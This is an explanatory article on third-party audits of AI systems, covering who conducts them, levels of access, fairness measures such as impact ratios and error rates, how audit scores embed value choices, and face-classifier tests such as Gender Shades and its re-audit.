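# Third-party audits of AI systems: methods and limits

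## What a third-party audit is and who conducts one

In a third-party audit of an AI system, people outside the organisation that built or runs the system check it against a stated claim or standard. They may also examine the organisation. An audit can cover a tool that ranks job applicants, a face recognition product, a social media feed, or the safety procedures of a company that trains large language models. AI systems inform decisions about work, policing and medical care, and the people affected can seldom inspect them. Developers can inspect their own systems, but they have an interest in a good result.

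Third-party auditors include academics, journalists, campaigning organisations, law firms, accounting firms and government bodies. They work in different ways and disagree about which of their activities count as audits.

### The parts of an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against "articulated expectations", with accountability as its purpose. *Auditing AI* (Aidinoff, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that apply to a system. An audit has a target, a claim or standard to assess it against, some access to the target, evidence, a judgement and a report.

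The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, conducted a third-party audit when it tested Amazon's face recognition product. The implicit standard was that the software should not mistake one person for another. The ACLU could submit photographs and read the results, and it found that the product wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. It judged the product error-prone and published the finding. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) recounts the dispute that followed. Amazon objected to the confidence threshold, which sets how sure the software must be before it reports a match. The ACLU had used 80 per cent, while Amazon recommended 99 per cent for public safety work. The ACLU answered that 80 per cent was the default setting. The two sides disagreed about whether the target was the product used as Amazon's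 guidance describes or the product as a police department would receive it.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to read each part. On the target, Birhane and colleagues exclude studies of hypothetical models that researchers trained themselves, but they accept a stand-in for a product that outsiders cannot reach. One audit of the exam-surveillance company Proctorio examined OpenCV, the open-source software on which Proctorio built its product. On the judgement, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter and requires an external audit to reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want the report to give the scope, the level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, recommendations, and the conditions under which the conclusions stay valid.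 They include the last item because developers keep changing their systems, so an accurate finding can become misleading within weeks.

Benchmarks, internal tests and impact assessments can produce results that look like those of an audit. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model's score becomes audit evidence once an independent examiner compares it with a claim about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring or characterising a property, "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and "audit" for using such work to give outsiders assurance. An internal test may use the same questions as an audit and produce the same score, but it isn't independent. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, would call a product team's check of its own work an "evaluation" or an "assurance" exercise. An impact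 assessment is more open-ended than an audit, and the organisation that deploys the system usually conducts it.

A certificate is a statement that a product or organisation has met a requirement. An audit can lead to a certificate, but a certificate does not always require an outside audit. Under the European Union's CE marking scheme, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, manufacturers may use tests and documentation to declare their own products compliant, and an accredited outside body must review the design only if the product is high-risk. Even a genuine pass covers only the standard that the examiner applied. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups under an ACLU test method, although its critics were suing over where it had obtained its photographs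 of faces, not over its accuracy. Using a weak or narrow audit to give a system undeserved credibility is usually called "audit washing".

### Where the practice comes from

Audit studies began as a way to measure discrimination by people. According to Vecchione and colleagues, US civic groups and researchers surveyed race relations in their own communities in the 1940s and 1950s, when they had no civil rights statutes and relied on persuasion. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large-scale tests of landlords and sellers. In a paired test, a Black and a white tester with matching ages, incomes and stories ask about the same home, so that a difference in treatment points to race. Researchers later used written applications instead of testers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés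 each, varying the names. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black-sounding names, so the first group received about 50 per cent more callbacks. (Vecchione and colleagues write that Black applicants were about 50 per cent less likely to hear back, but the correct figure is about a third.) Members of the group behind *Auditing AI* coined the term "algorithm audit" in 2014, and researchers began to test online platforms with "sock puppets", programs that impersonate users, in place of human testers.

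Financial auditing supplied a second model, in which a professional examines a company's confidential records and states whether its accounts are sound. The two models lead to different definitions of an audit. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as querying a system repeatedly and observing its output. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, described it to Scheffler (2026, *Opening AI's black box*) as finding out how a system works "without direct access to the internals". *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* instead proposes audits that require the auditor to have formal access to the system. Much of the confusion over who counts as a third party comes from this disagreement about whether someone without formal access can conduct an audit.

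### First, second and third parties

Raji and colleagues set out the usual scheme, which classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee (the organisation being examined). In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, or someone it hires, examines them. For example, a public agency might check a system for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body takes on the specific task of auditing the company, usually against a pre-determined standard. Raji and colleagues give two examples of third-party auditors: Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook engaged to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, and the US Food and Drug Administration when it examines a medical AI tool before sale.

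Writers on AI often define the term differently. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, calls hired firms such as PwC and Deloitte "second-party" auditors and reserves "third-party" for people with no contract with the company being audited. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the terms the same way. Birhane and colleagues instead divide auditors into internal and external, again by contract, so an outside firm hired by the company counts as an "internal auditor".

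| Who examines the system | Raji and colleagues | AI Now Institute | Birhane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own audit team | First-party | First-party | Internal |
| A firm that the company hires to audit it | Third-party | Second-party | Internal |
| A journalist or academic with no contract | Not conventionally an audit | Third-party | External |

In the broad sense, a third-party audit is one done by anyone outside the organisation, which includes both of the last two rows. This sense is convenient for comparing methods, since a hired firm and a newspaper may run the same test. But the contract matters a great deal when judging how far to trust the result.

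A contracted auditor can see internal documents and data, but it depends on the auditee, which chooses and pays it. For example, ORCAA, a consultancy, audited hiring assessments made by HireVue, a company that sells video interview software. HireVue commissioned the audit and defined its scope, and critics later accused the company of misrepresenting ORCAA's analysis. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in its tools but, as Birhane and colleagues note, announced changes only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* collects remedies for this dependence, largely from accountancy: barring auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, or having the government select them.

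Uninvited outsiders choose their own targets and publish what they like, but *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that they may have to rely on publicly available data. The company can dismiss their methods, ignore the result or retaliate. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, gives official auditors and outside researchers different roles. It requires a yearly audit by an independent organisation, which must assess with "a reasonable level of assurance" whether the platform complies with the Act (quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, 2024). A separate article lets "vetted researchers" apply for access to platform data, but they do not issue the official audit.

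### Who conducts audits

Academics have produced some of the best-known uninvited audits. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender. Journalists also conduct uninvited audits. In 2016, ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, investigated COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Civil society groups do so too, as the ACLU did when it tested Amazon's product. Some lawyers also act uninvited. Foxglove, a British non-profit, challenged the algorithm that graded school-leaving exams in England in 2020, and the authorities abandoned the algorithm. Other lawyers work for the organization being audited. The law firm Luminos.Law, for example, helps companies comply with regulations and markets much of its work as privileged and confidential.

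Specialist audit firms, such as BABL AI, and accounting and consulting firms conduct audits under contract. Deloitte has proposed applying its own methods to audits under the Digital Services Act where the law leaves the parameters open. The AI Now Institute cites this as a sign that a market for audits developed before anyone settled what the audits should measure.

Third-party auditors can be public bodies with legal powers. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, examines documents, runs tests and interviews key staff, then gives the organisation one of four ratings from "high" to "very limited" assurance. It can also impose fines, and it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. National audit offices, which check how governments spend money, have also begun to audit algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit published an examination of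 nine government algorithms in 2022.

Evaluation institutes, the newest type, test the most capable general-purpose models, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, and METR is a non-profit organisation. It is debatable whether their work counts as auditing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, treats "third-party assessments" as a separate subject from AI auditing and says they complement internal safety processes but don't replace them. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI auditing, in the full sense they define, does not yet exist, but they count METR's review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels.

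Birhane and colleagues made the broadest survey of this activity, subtitled "The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability". They gathered 341 academic papers from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022. They also read the reports and websites of selected auditors outside academia, grouped into categories partly inspired by an earlier field scan. Most of the academic audits examined a product, model or algorithm. Others examined datasets, and 15 "ecosystem" audits examined the people and institutions around a system. The remaining papers discussed auditing itself. Some form of "bias" appears in 32.5 per cent of the product audits' abstracts, and "accountability" in 14 per cent. "Accountability" appears in a third of the ecosystem audits' abstracts, but that is only five papers.

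Their main conclusion is that academic audits are good at measurement but lead to little change, while journalists' audits have the strongest record of consequences. They credit investigations by ProPublica and The Markup, another non-profit newsroom, with helping to bring about a US government settlement that required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements, and the end of an algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients for liver transplants. However, the comparison is uneven, because they included every academic paper that met their criteria but only two news outlets, which they chose for their prominence. Newsrooms become prominent partly because their stories have effects, so the survey shows that a journalist's audit can force a change but not how often such audits do. They also find, in several fields, that an audit that names a company and makes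 a specific demand is harder to ignore than one that finds fault with an industry, and this point is more persuasive.

### What the auditor can see

The names for levels of access come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define them most fully in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and see the outputs, such as submitting résumés to a hiring tool and reading the scores. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider this the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and works whatever the system's design.

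With white-box access, an auditor can inspect a model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output). The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a dormant ability or bias emerges. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and might include the probabilities behind each answer. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor may run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it.

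An auditor cannot tell from a model's internals why the developer chose its training data or what the company did when an earlier test went badly. Answering these questions requires what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access: source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues add system logs, board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff. Interviews can show where employees depart from a written procedure.

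The access labels are not used consistently. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access, while Brundage and colleagues include it in white-box access, so an auditor who reports "white-box access" may or may not have seen the data. This ambiguity has rarely mattered for frontier systems, because most outside evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

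### Basic measures of fairness

Many audits test whether a system treats groups differently, and they often use the same few calculations. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women to interview. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool advances, which is 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes, here 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

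US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. Under this rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anybody intended it. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78 and the employer would have a disparity to explain, so a single applicant can change the result when numbers are small. The ratio and the gap can also give different impressions. If the tool advanced five men and three women, the gap would be only 0.02, but the impact ratio would be 0.6.

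Unlike these figures, error rates depend on which applicants could do the job. Suppose half of each group is qualified and the tool sorts the applicants as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, advanced | 45 | 35 |
| Qualified, rejected | 5 | 15 |
| Unqualified, advanced | 5 | 5 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 45 | 45 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system wrongly flags. Here the predicted outcome is being qualified, and the tool wrongly advances 5 of the 50 unqualified people in each group, a rate of 0.1. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. That is 5 of 50 qualified men, or 0.1, and 15 of 50 qualified women, or 0.3, so the tool is three times as likely to reject a qualified woman as a qualified man. Which error causes harm depends on how the tool is used. A false positive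 in hiring gives an applicant an undeserved interview, but in a tool like COMPAS it labels a defendant who would not have reoffended as dangerous.

The measures can also contradict each other. If 50 men and only 40 women were qualified, and the tool advanced exactly those people, both error rates would be zero for both groups, but the impact ratio would still be 0.8. An auditor therefore has to decide which measure expresses the standard, and the available data often favor selection rates. Employers seldom find out how rejected applicants would have performed, which they would need to know to calculate error rates, but they can calculate selection rates by counting who applied and who advanced. New York City's law on automated hiring tools relies on these counts.

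## How an audit turns a system into a score

An impact ratio of 0.8 describes how a tool treated one group relative to another. To judge whether the tool is acceptable, an auditor also has to decide how much that disparity matters, to whom it matters, and what else about the tool matters. *The algorithm audit* (Brown, Davidovic and Hasan, 2021) proposes an instrument for making these decisions in a fixed order. The three, an astronomer and two philosophers with ties to the audit firm BABL AI, call it a sketch that needs further work. It is still a good guide to scoring, because any audit that ends in a score involves the same decisions, whether or not the auditor writes them down.

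### From purpose to result

Brown and colleagues define an ethical audit as one that assesses an algorithm's negative impact on people's rights and interests and identifies the features or situations that cause it. They concentrate on harm because regulators mainly want to find and limit it.

The auditor starts with the purpose of the audit. A regulator may want to know whether a bank's lending algorithm meets a legal standard, a vendor or buyer may want to manage its risks, and a voter or investor may want a general ethical assessment. The auditor then describes the context: who deploys the algorithm, what they think it is for, how people use its outputs, whether a human can intervene, and how well the training data represent the people the algorithm is applied to. Because of context, two banks with identical software could receive very different audits. The harm from a loan-risk score,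 for example, may come less from statistical bias than from how a loan officer uses the score.

The auditor next lists the stakeholders and their interests, but does not rank the interests yet. The paper's example is a fictitious AI system that grades essays in an English class. Its stakeholders include students, parents, teachers, the school, the vendor, any education regulator, and society at large, which belongs on almost every such list. The auditor includes every interest that the algorithm might plausibly affect. If members of a group face different risks, the auditor splits the group, for instance by considering students of colour separately.

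The auditor then assesses the algorithm on a set of "metrics", the authors' word for its ethically important features. They propose thirteen.

| Category | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Bias | Societal bias (an advantage or disadvantage that reflects an existing social one); statistical bias (a gap between predicted and true values) |
| Effectiveness | Accuracy; stability when irrelevant details of the input change; efficient use of data |
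| Transparency | How well people can know the algorithm's structure, the reasons for an output, the fact that it is in use, and what happens to their data |
| Direct impacts | Potential for abuse; infringement of legal rights |
| Security and access | Who can use the algorithm; who can reach its data |

Ideally, the auditor scores each metric without considering the other metrics or anyone's interests. To assess societal bias, the auditor checks whether members of some group systematically receive higher or lower scores from the system, and records the result before considering who is harmed. The authors concede that the direct impacts do not fit this scheme, since an auditor cannot identify a rights infringement without considering the people who hold those rights.

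In a "relevancy matrix," the auditor judges how much poor performance on each metric could threaten each interest. The paper fills in four cells for the students whose essays the system grades.

| Student's interest | Societal bias | Transparency of data use and collection |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low relevance | High relevance |
| Non-discrimination | High relevance | Medium relevance |

A grader that marks poorer students down does not threaten their privacy by doing so, so that cell gets a low rating. How much students know about the use of their data, and whether they consent to it, matters a great deal for privacy. It also matters somewhat for discrimination, because the vendor might use the data to update the algorithm and make a bias worse. Because these ratings depend only on the context, one team can fill in the matrix while another tests the software, and an auditor can reuse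 the matrix for a similar grader.

The result is a pair of values for each cell, the metric score followed by the relevance. The paper gives its fictitious grader no metric scores, but if the grader did badly on societal bias, the pair for non-discrimination would be (low, high), meaning poor performance on a highly relevant metric, and the pair for privacy would be (low, low). The same findings can lead different people to different verdicts. A regulator would look for (low, high) pairs among the interests it has authority to protect. A company managing its risks would want a detailed explanation of every such pair. Someone making a general ethical assessment might reject the system for doing badly on almost any metric relevant to the interests they care about.

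Each value can be a number, a grade such as "bad" or "good", or a narrative. Brown and colleagues consider a narrative the most informative, but they expect some industries with narrow uses, such as credit scoring and tenant screening, to prefer numbers because numbers make products easier to compare. All three forms need a standard rubric, which the paper leaves to later work. The paper also lists the pairs without combining them, so anyone who wants one number for a whole system has to supply a rule for doing so.

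### Where judgement enters

The list of interests limits which harms can appear in the result. If the auditor of the essay grader forgets the teachers, the audit cannot register a loss of their professional discretion. Ranking the harms takes further judgement. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments* (Hasan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which draws on four years of work for clients, describes a method that multiplies the size of each potential harm by its likelihood, then does the same for the closest alternative without AI. A self-driving car that hits fewer pedestrians than human drivers do would score well. But if people of colour made up a larger share of its victims than of human drivers' victims, the paper would still count the harm as significant. The assessors have to bring in a view about how harm should be distributed, because the multiplication does not include one.

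The choice of metric can change how good a system looks. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a child-welfare model that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. The model predicts which children will enter a protection programme that separates them from their families, which happens to about 3 in 1,000. The headline figure was an "area under the curve" of 0.94, meaning that, given one randomly chosen child who was separated and one who was not, the model assigns the separated child the higher risk 94 per cent of the time. The auditors thought caseworkers should see the detection rate instead. At the cut-off in use, which flags roughly the top 5 per cent of children, the model caught 73 per cent of the separations.

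These figures also imply that only about 4 per cent of the model's alerts would concern a child who was later separated. Among 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated, and the model would flag 5,000, including about 219 of the 300. An auditor could truthfully report 94, 73 or 4 per cent for the same model, depending on the measure.

The choice of groups matters as much. In an invented example, a hiring tool advances 50 of 100 white men, 50 of 100 Black men, 50 of 100 white women and 35 of 100 Black women. The selection rate is 0.425 for women and 0.5 for men, an impact ratio of 0.85, and comparing Black with white applicants gives the same figures. The tool satisfies the four-fifths rule in both comparisons. But the ratio for Black women against any of the other three groups is 0.7, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found a similar effect in a Brazilian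 system that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. Differences between the sexes grew when they also divided patients by age. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9 per cent of the system's positive predictions were correct for men and 39.3 per cent for women.

Thresholds need a justification too. Brown and colleagues want to know how a landlord chose the score below which software rejects a tenant, and how small changes to it would affect people of different incomes. Someone must also decide what counts as selection before calculating a selection rate. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which Brown, Davidovic and Hasan later wrote with three colleagues, borrows the term "choice moments" for such decisions. It requires the auditee to justify them, for example by explaining why it used interview rates rather than hiring rates. The paper also discusses a tool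 that splits its list of candidates into pages. If recruiters mostly contact people on the first page, the tool could disadvantage women by putting most of them on page two, even if it lists equal numbers of men and women overall.

Last, the auditor chooses how to weight the parts. In another invented example, an auditor scores two hiring tools from 0 to 1 on equal accuracy (how similar their accuracy is across groups) and recourse (how easily a rejected applicant can challenge a decision and have it corrected). Tool A scores 0.9 on equal accuracy and 0.5 on recourse. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its total is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

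| | Equal accuracy | Recourse | Total if accuracy weighs 0.7 and recourse 0.3 | Total if accuracy weighs 0.3 and recourse 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Tool B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

Tool A wins with the first weights and tool B with the second, although the measurements are the same. With equal weights they tie at 0.70, so the ranking depends entirely on which feature the auditor considers more important. The weights also determine how much of one feature makes up for a loss in the other. With the first weights, a rise of about 0.23 in recourse makes up for a fall of 0.1 in equal accuracy. An auditor who thinks that no amount of accuracy can make up for poor recourse should not use a weighted sum. They could instead require at least 0.6 on each part, in which case tool A would fail.

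Published weights can mislead when an auditor scores many systems. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) compared the stated weight of each component in well-known indices with its real influence, measured by how much the variation in the totals would shrink if that component were fixed. They imagine a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. If the three are uncorrelated and publication scores have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78 per cent of the variation in the totals and each of the others for 11 per cent. (The paper mistakenly gives less than 2 per cent for the others.) In the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 per cent but only about 9 per cent of the influence. Similarly, if all the hiring tools in a ranking offered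 nearly the same recourse, even a weight of 0.7 on recourse would do little to separate them.

### Theories that go unexamined

Every score in these examples depends on the assumption that the tool measures something real. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) argues that audits of hiring software usually don't test this assumption. It discusses "emotion detection" software that judges from a video interview whether a candidate is trustworthy. An auditor could find that the software gives men and women equal scores without checking whether facial expressions reveal trustworthiness, a claim for which the paper finds no sound scientific support. Sloane's *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* warns that audits can therefore legitimise technologies that should not exist.

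Their alternative is a matrix with seven elements: the tool's name, the stage of hiring at which employers use it, its goal, its data, its function, the assumption that makes it seem useful, and where that assumption comes from (its "epistemological roots"). They used public information and historical research to fill in the matrix for four commercial products that employers use to screen applicants.

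| | Hiretual | Codility | Pymetrics | Humantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: to assess | Experience | Skill | Ability | Personality |
| Data | Résumés, professional and social media profiles, a proprietary database | Coding tests | Scores from games played by applicants and workers | Résumés, LinkedIn and Twitter profiles |
| Function | Matches profiles to jobs | Screens by test performance | Screens by performance in the games | Matches personality profiles to jobs |
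| Assumption | Profiles can show who fits a job | Coding tests predict job skills | Play predicts success at work | Personality predicts who fits a job |
| Roots | Social network theory | Vocational aptitude testing | Eugenics, with its idea of innate ability that tests reveal | The theory of stable personality types |

An auditor can derive tests from the assumptions behind a system. The theory behind Humantic's product holds that personality is stable, so the software should give a person the same result regardless of the résumé's file type. An outsider can check this without seeing the code. Failing the test would be strong evidence against the tool, but passing would show little, since software that graded applicants by height would also give stable results. To find out whether a tool predicts success at work, the auditor needs data on how people performed after they were hired.

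The row on roots is the least convincing part of the matrix. A disreputable origin is a good reason to examine an assumption closely, but it does not show whether a particular game predicts performance in a particular job. Sloane and colleagues present the matrix as a proposal and say researchers still need to study whether it reduces harm.

They include Brown and colleagues among those whose metrics describe an algorithm's behaviour well but its historical and social setting poorly. The criticism is only partly fair, because Brown and colleagues insist on context, count the surrounding human decisions as part of the algorithm, and let the auditor compare a tool's accuracy with what its vendor promised. But none of their thirteen metrics assesses whether the theory behind a tool is valid, so an auditor could complete the whole audit of a trustworthiness detector without investigating whether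 faces reveal trustworthiness.

Sloane and colleagues also object to auditing one tool at a time. An employer may use one program to invite applications and another to rank the résumés. If the first seldom invites women, even a fair ranking program can rank only the few women who applied.

### Who sets the scope and the objective

An audit of Pymetrics later led to a dispute about scope. The company asks a client's best current employees to play its games, then looks for applicants who play like them. The computer scientist Christo Wilson and his team did the audit under contract. They inspected source code, documentation and internal data, checked that the models took no demographic data as inputs, and concluded that the company's process met the four-fifths rule. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) recounts that, from the start, the audit did not cover whether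 the games were a rational or ethical way to assess applicants, or how the process treated combined groups such as Black women. The team argued that enforcing the rule for combined groups could mean choosing a less accurate model, and that the relevant US regulators did not recognise such groups. Geiger and colleagues answer that New York City, San Francisco and Canada explicitly prohibit discrimination of this kind, and that US federal guidance treats the apparent exclusion of a subgroup as a possible sign of discrimination.

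They conclude that setting an audit's scope is a political act, drawing on a distinction from the sociologist Bruno Latour. An audit of a "matter of fact" is meant to settle a specific empirical question, while an audit of a "matter of concern" leaves room for people to disagree about what the question should be. For example, a statistician can establish whether a coin is biased or whether the person tossing it cheats, but no number of tosses will show whether a coin toss is a fair way to decide the issue.

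ShotSpotter, a system of street microphones that alerts police to gunfire, illustrates the difference. The company publicly claimed 97 per cent accuracy. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, examined 21 months of police records and found that 86 per cent of responses to the alerts ended with no reported crime. A company-commissioned report countered that someone may have fired a gun even if officers filed no report. The two sides disagree about what counts as an error, and better data might settle that. But some critics object that police place the microphones mainly in poor and minority neighbourhoods and so watch those residents more closely, an objection that even perfect accuracy would not answer.

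Geiger and colleagues argue persuasively that a narrow audit cannot settle a dispute of this kind, but their own measure of success is too generous. They count an audit as a success if it builds the public's capacity to hold institutions to account. They therefore credit both the ShotSpotter efforts, which the company largely blocked, and the Pymetrics audit, because the controversy led an academic conference to change its rules on conflicts of interest. It is hard to see how an audit could fail by this standard. They say that only one of their four cases, *Gender Shades*, satisfied the original complaint. It tested face classification software and reported error rates that the companies accepted and then reduced.

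Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, turn from the audit's scope to the system's objective. Their main example is a US health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. They call it "bias laundering", even if nobody intends to deceive, when an institution turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, an auditor checks the system against that target, and the public receives the result with the authority of an audit.

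Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test" that adds four questions to an audit. Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider, including doing without AI? Who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and can a public body change supplier? Who benefits, and who bears the burden of errors, including the work of filing appeals? Who can contest a decision, or influence the system's objective before deployment? They would add these questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews, but only for systems that materially affect matters such as work, health or welfare.

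They anticipate the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to legislators. They agree that auditors should not make policy, but reply that a system's objective is already a policy choice, and that treating it as a technical specification shields it from scrutiny. The reply is sound, but the test has no rule for what should follow from the answers. An auditor who found that a ministry had chosen a poor objective, for bad reasons but within its legal powers, would have no basis in the test for giving a failing grade.

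### Whether explicit scoring exposes the choices

A defender of scoring can answer these critics that every auditor makes such choices, and that a written score at least shows them. *The Algorithm Audit* (Brown, 2021), a blog post about the instrument, similarly argues that separating the metrics, which describe the algorithm, from the interests, which involve values, makes the auditor consider each stakeholder explicitly. The separation also helps critics identify exactly what they dispute. A parent could accept the essay grader's measured bias and dispute only how relevant the auditor rated it. Likewise, anyone who cares more about recourse than equal accuracy can reverse the weights in the example above and see tool B move ahead.

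The Pymetrics dispute partly supports this answer. Wilson's team published its contract, scope of work and budget and stated what it had left out, so critics knew exactly what to challenge. Unlike those critics, *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the audit as an example of accountable AI done well. But Pymetrics left out the team's qualifications when it advertised itself as independently audited. It described the team's access to its code and data, although the paper said that the company had set the scope.

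Some choices stay hidden even when the auditor publishes the formula. A criterion's stated weight may differ from its actual influence on the score, as Paruolo and colleagues found. Each grade also depends on judgement, so two auditors might read the same privacy notice and rate its transparency differently, one "medium" and the other "high". *Thumb on the scale* (2026), on evaluations in which an AI model acts as judge, recommends recording the reason for every verdict and reporting disagreement among judges instead of hiding it in an average. Both recommendations would suit human auditors, though the paper does not test the first and tests the second only in part.

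Another remedy is to write the criteria in advance. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* are public, and the auditor reports whether the system meets each one. This leaves less room for an auditor to adjust a grade, but it gives more influence to whoever writes the criteria. The paper, written entirely by employees of a company that sells such audits, acknowledges that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass in order to win clients.

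An auditor with enough access can also reveal a system's objective. The developers of the child-welfare model had considered five possible targets. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that the developers chose separation from the family because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to the violations of children's rights that the system was supposed to find. Many children who suffer severe violations never enter a separation programme. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Six years later the auditors published the main findings without naming the country, and could not say whether the ministry had adopted any of their recommendations.

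Explicit scoring therefore addresses the complaint that a number hides its author's values, as long as the auditor publishes the reasoning with the number. It does much less for people who object that they had no part in the choice. A job applicant who thinks recourse deserves more weight can recalculate the totals, but the employer can still buy tool A.

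## Tests with inputs the auditor constructs

Outside auditors can get evidence most easily by testing a system on inputs they have collected or written, such as photographs or résumés. These tests need only black-box access, so a university team can test a commercial product without the company's help, and sometimes without its knowledge.

### Labelled sets and matched pairs

One common design uses a labelled test set. The auditor collects many inputs, labels each with the right answer and the group it belongs to, runs them through the system and compares the groups' error rates. Suppose a face classifier mistakes 30 per cent of the darker-skinned women in the set for men, but almost none of the lighter-skinned men for women. The classifier clearly works badly for darker-skinned women in photographs like these. The auditor cannot yet say that skin colour causes the errors, because the women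 may also be older than the men, or their photographs may be more poorly lit.

In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ in only one attribute, such as a résumé under a man's name and the same résumé under a woman's. If the outputs differ consistently over many pairs, the name must have caused the difference.

This uses the same logic as the old paired tests of landlords, but it works better on software than on people. No two human testers are exactly alike. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to assign names at random to different résumés and compare averages. With a language model, an auditor can start a fresh session for each version and come close to seeing how the same applicant would have fared under another name.

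Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. An auditor can reduce the randomness, or repeat some prompts to measure it. The test also supports causal claims only about what the auditor changed. An auditor who changes a first name as a proxy for gender may also be changing what the prompt suggests about the person's age, class or ethnicity.

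### *Gender Shades* and the re-audit

*Gender Shades* (2018) is the best-known audit with a labelled set. Existing collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so a product could score well on them and still fail for people with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled each person as a man or a woman from the name, title and photograph. A dermatologist assigned the final skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. The researchers grouped the first three types as "lighter" and the last three as "darker".

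They then ran the photographs through the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. Microsoft's overall error rate was 6.3 per cent, but its rate was 20.8 per cent for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. Neither skin type nor sex alone explained the differences. Face++ misclassified 0.7 per cent of darker-skinned men and 6 per cent of lighter-skinned women, but 34.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

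*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Error rate, per cent | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, re-audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 0.8 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 0.3 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 |
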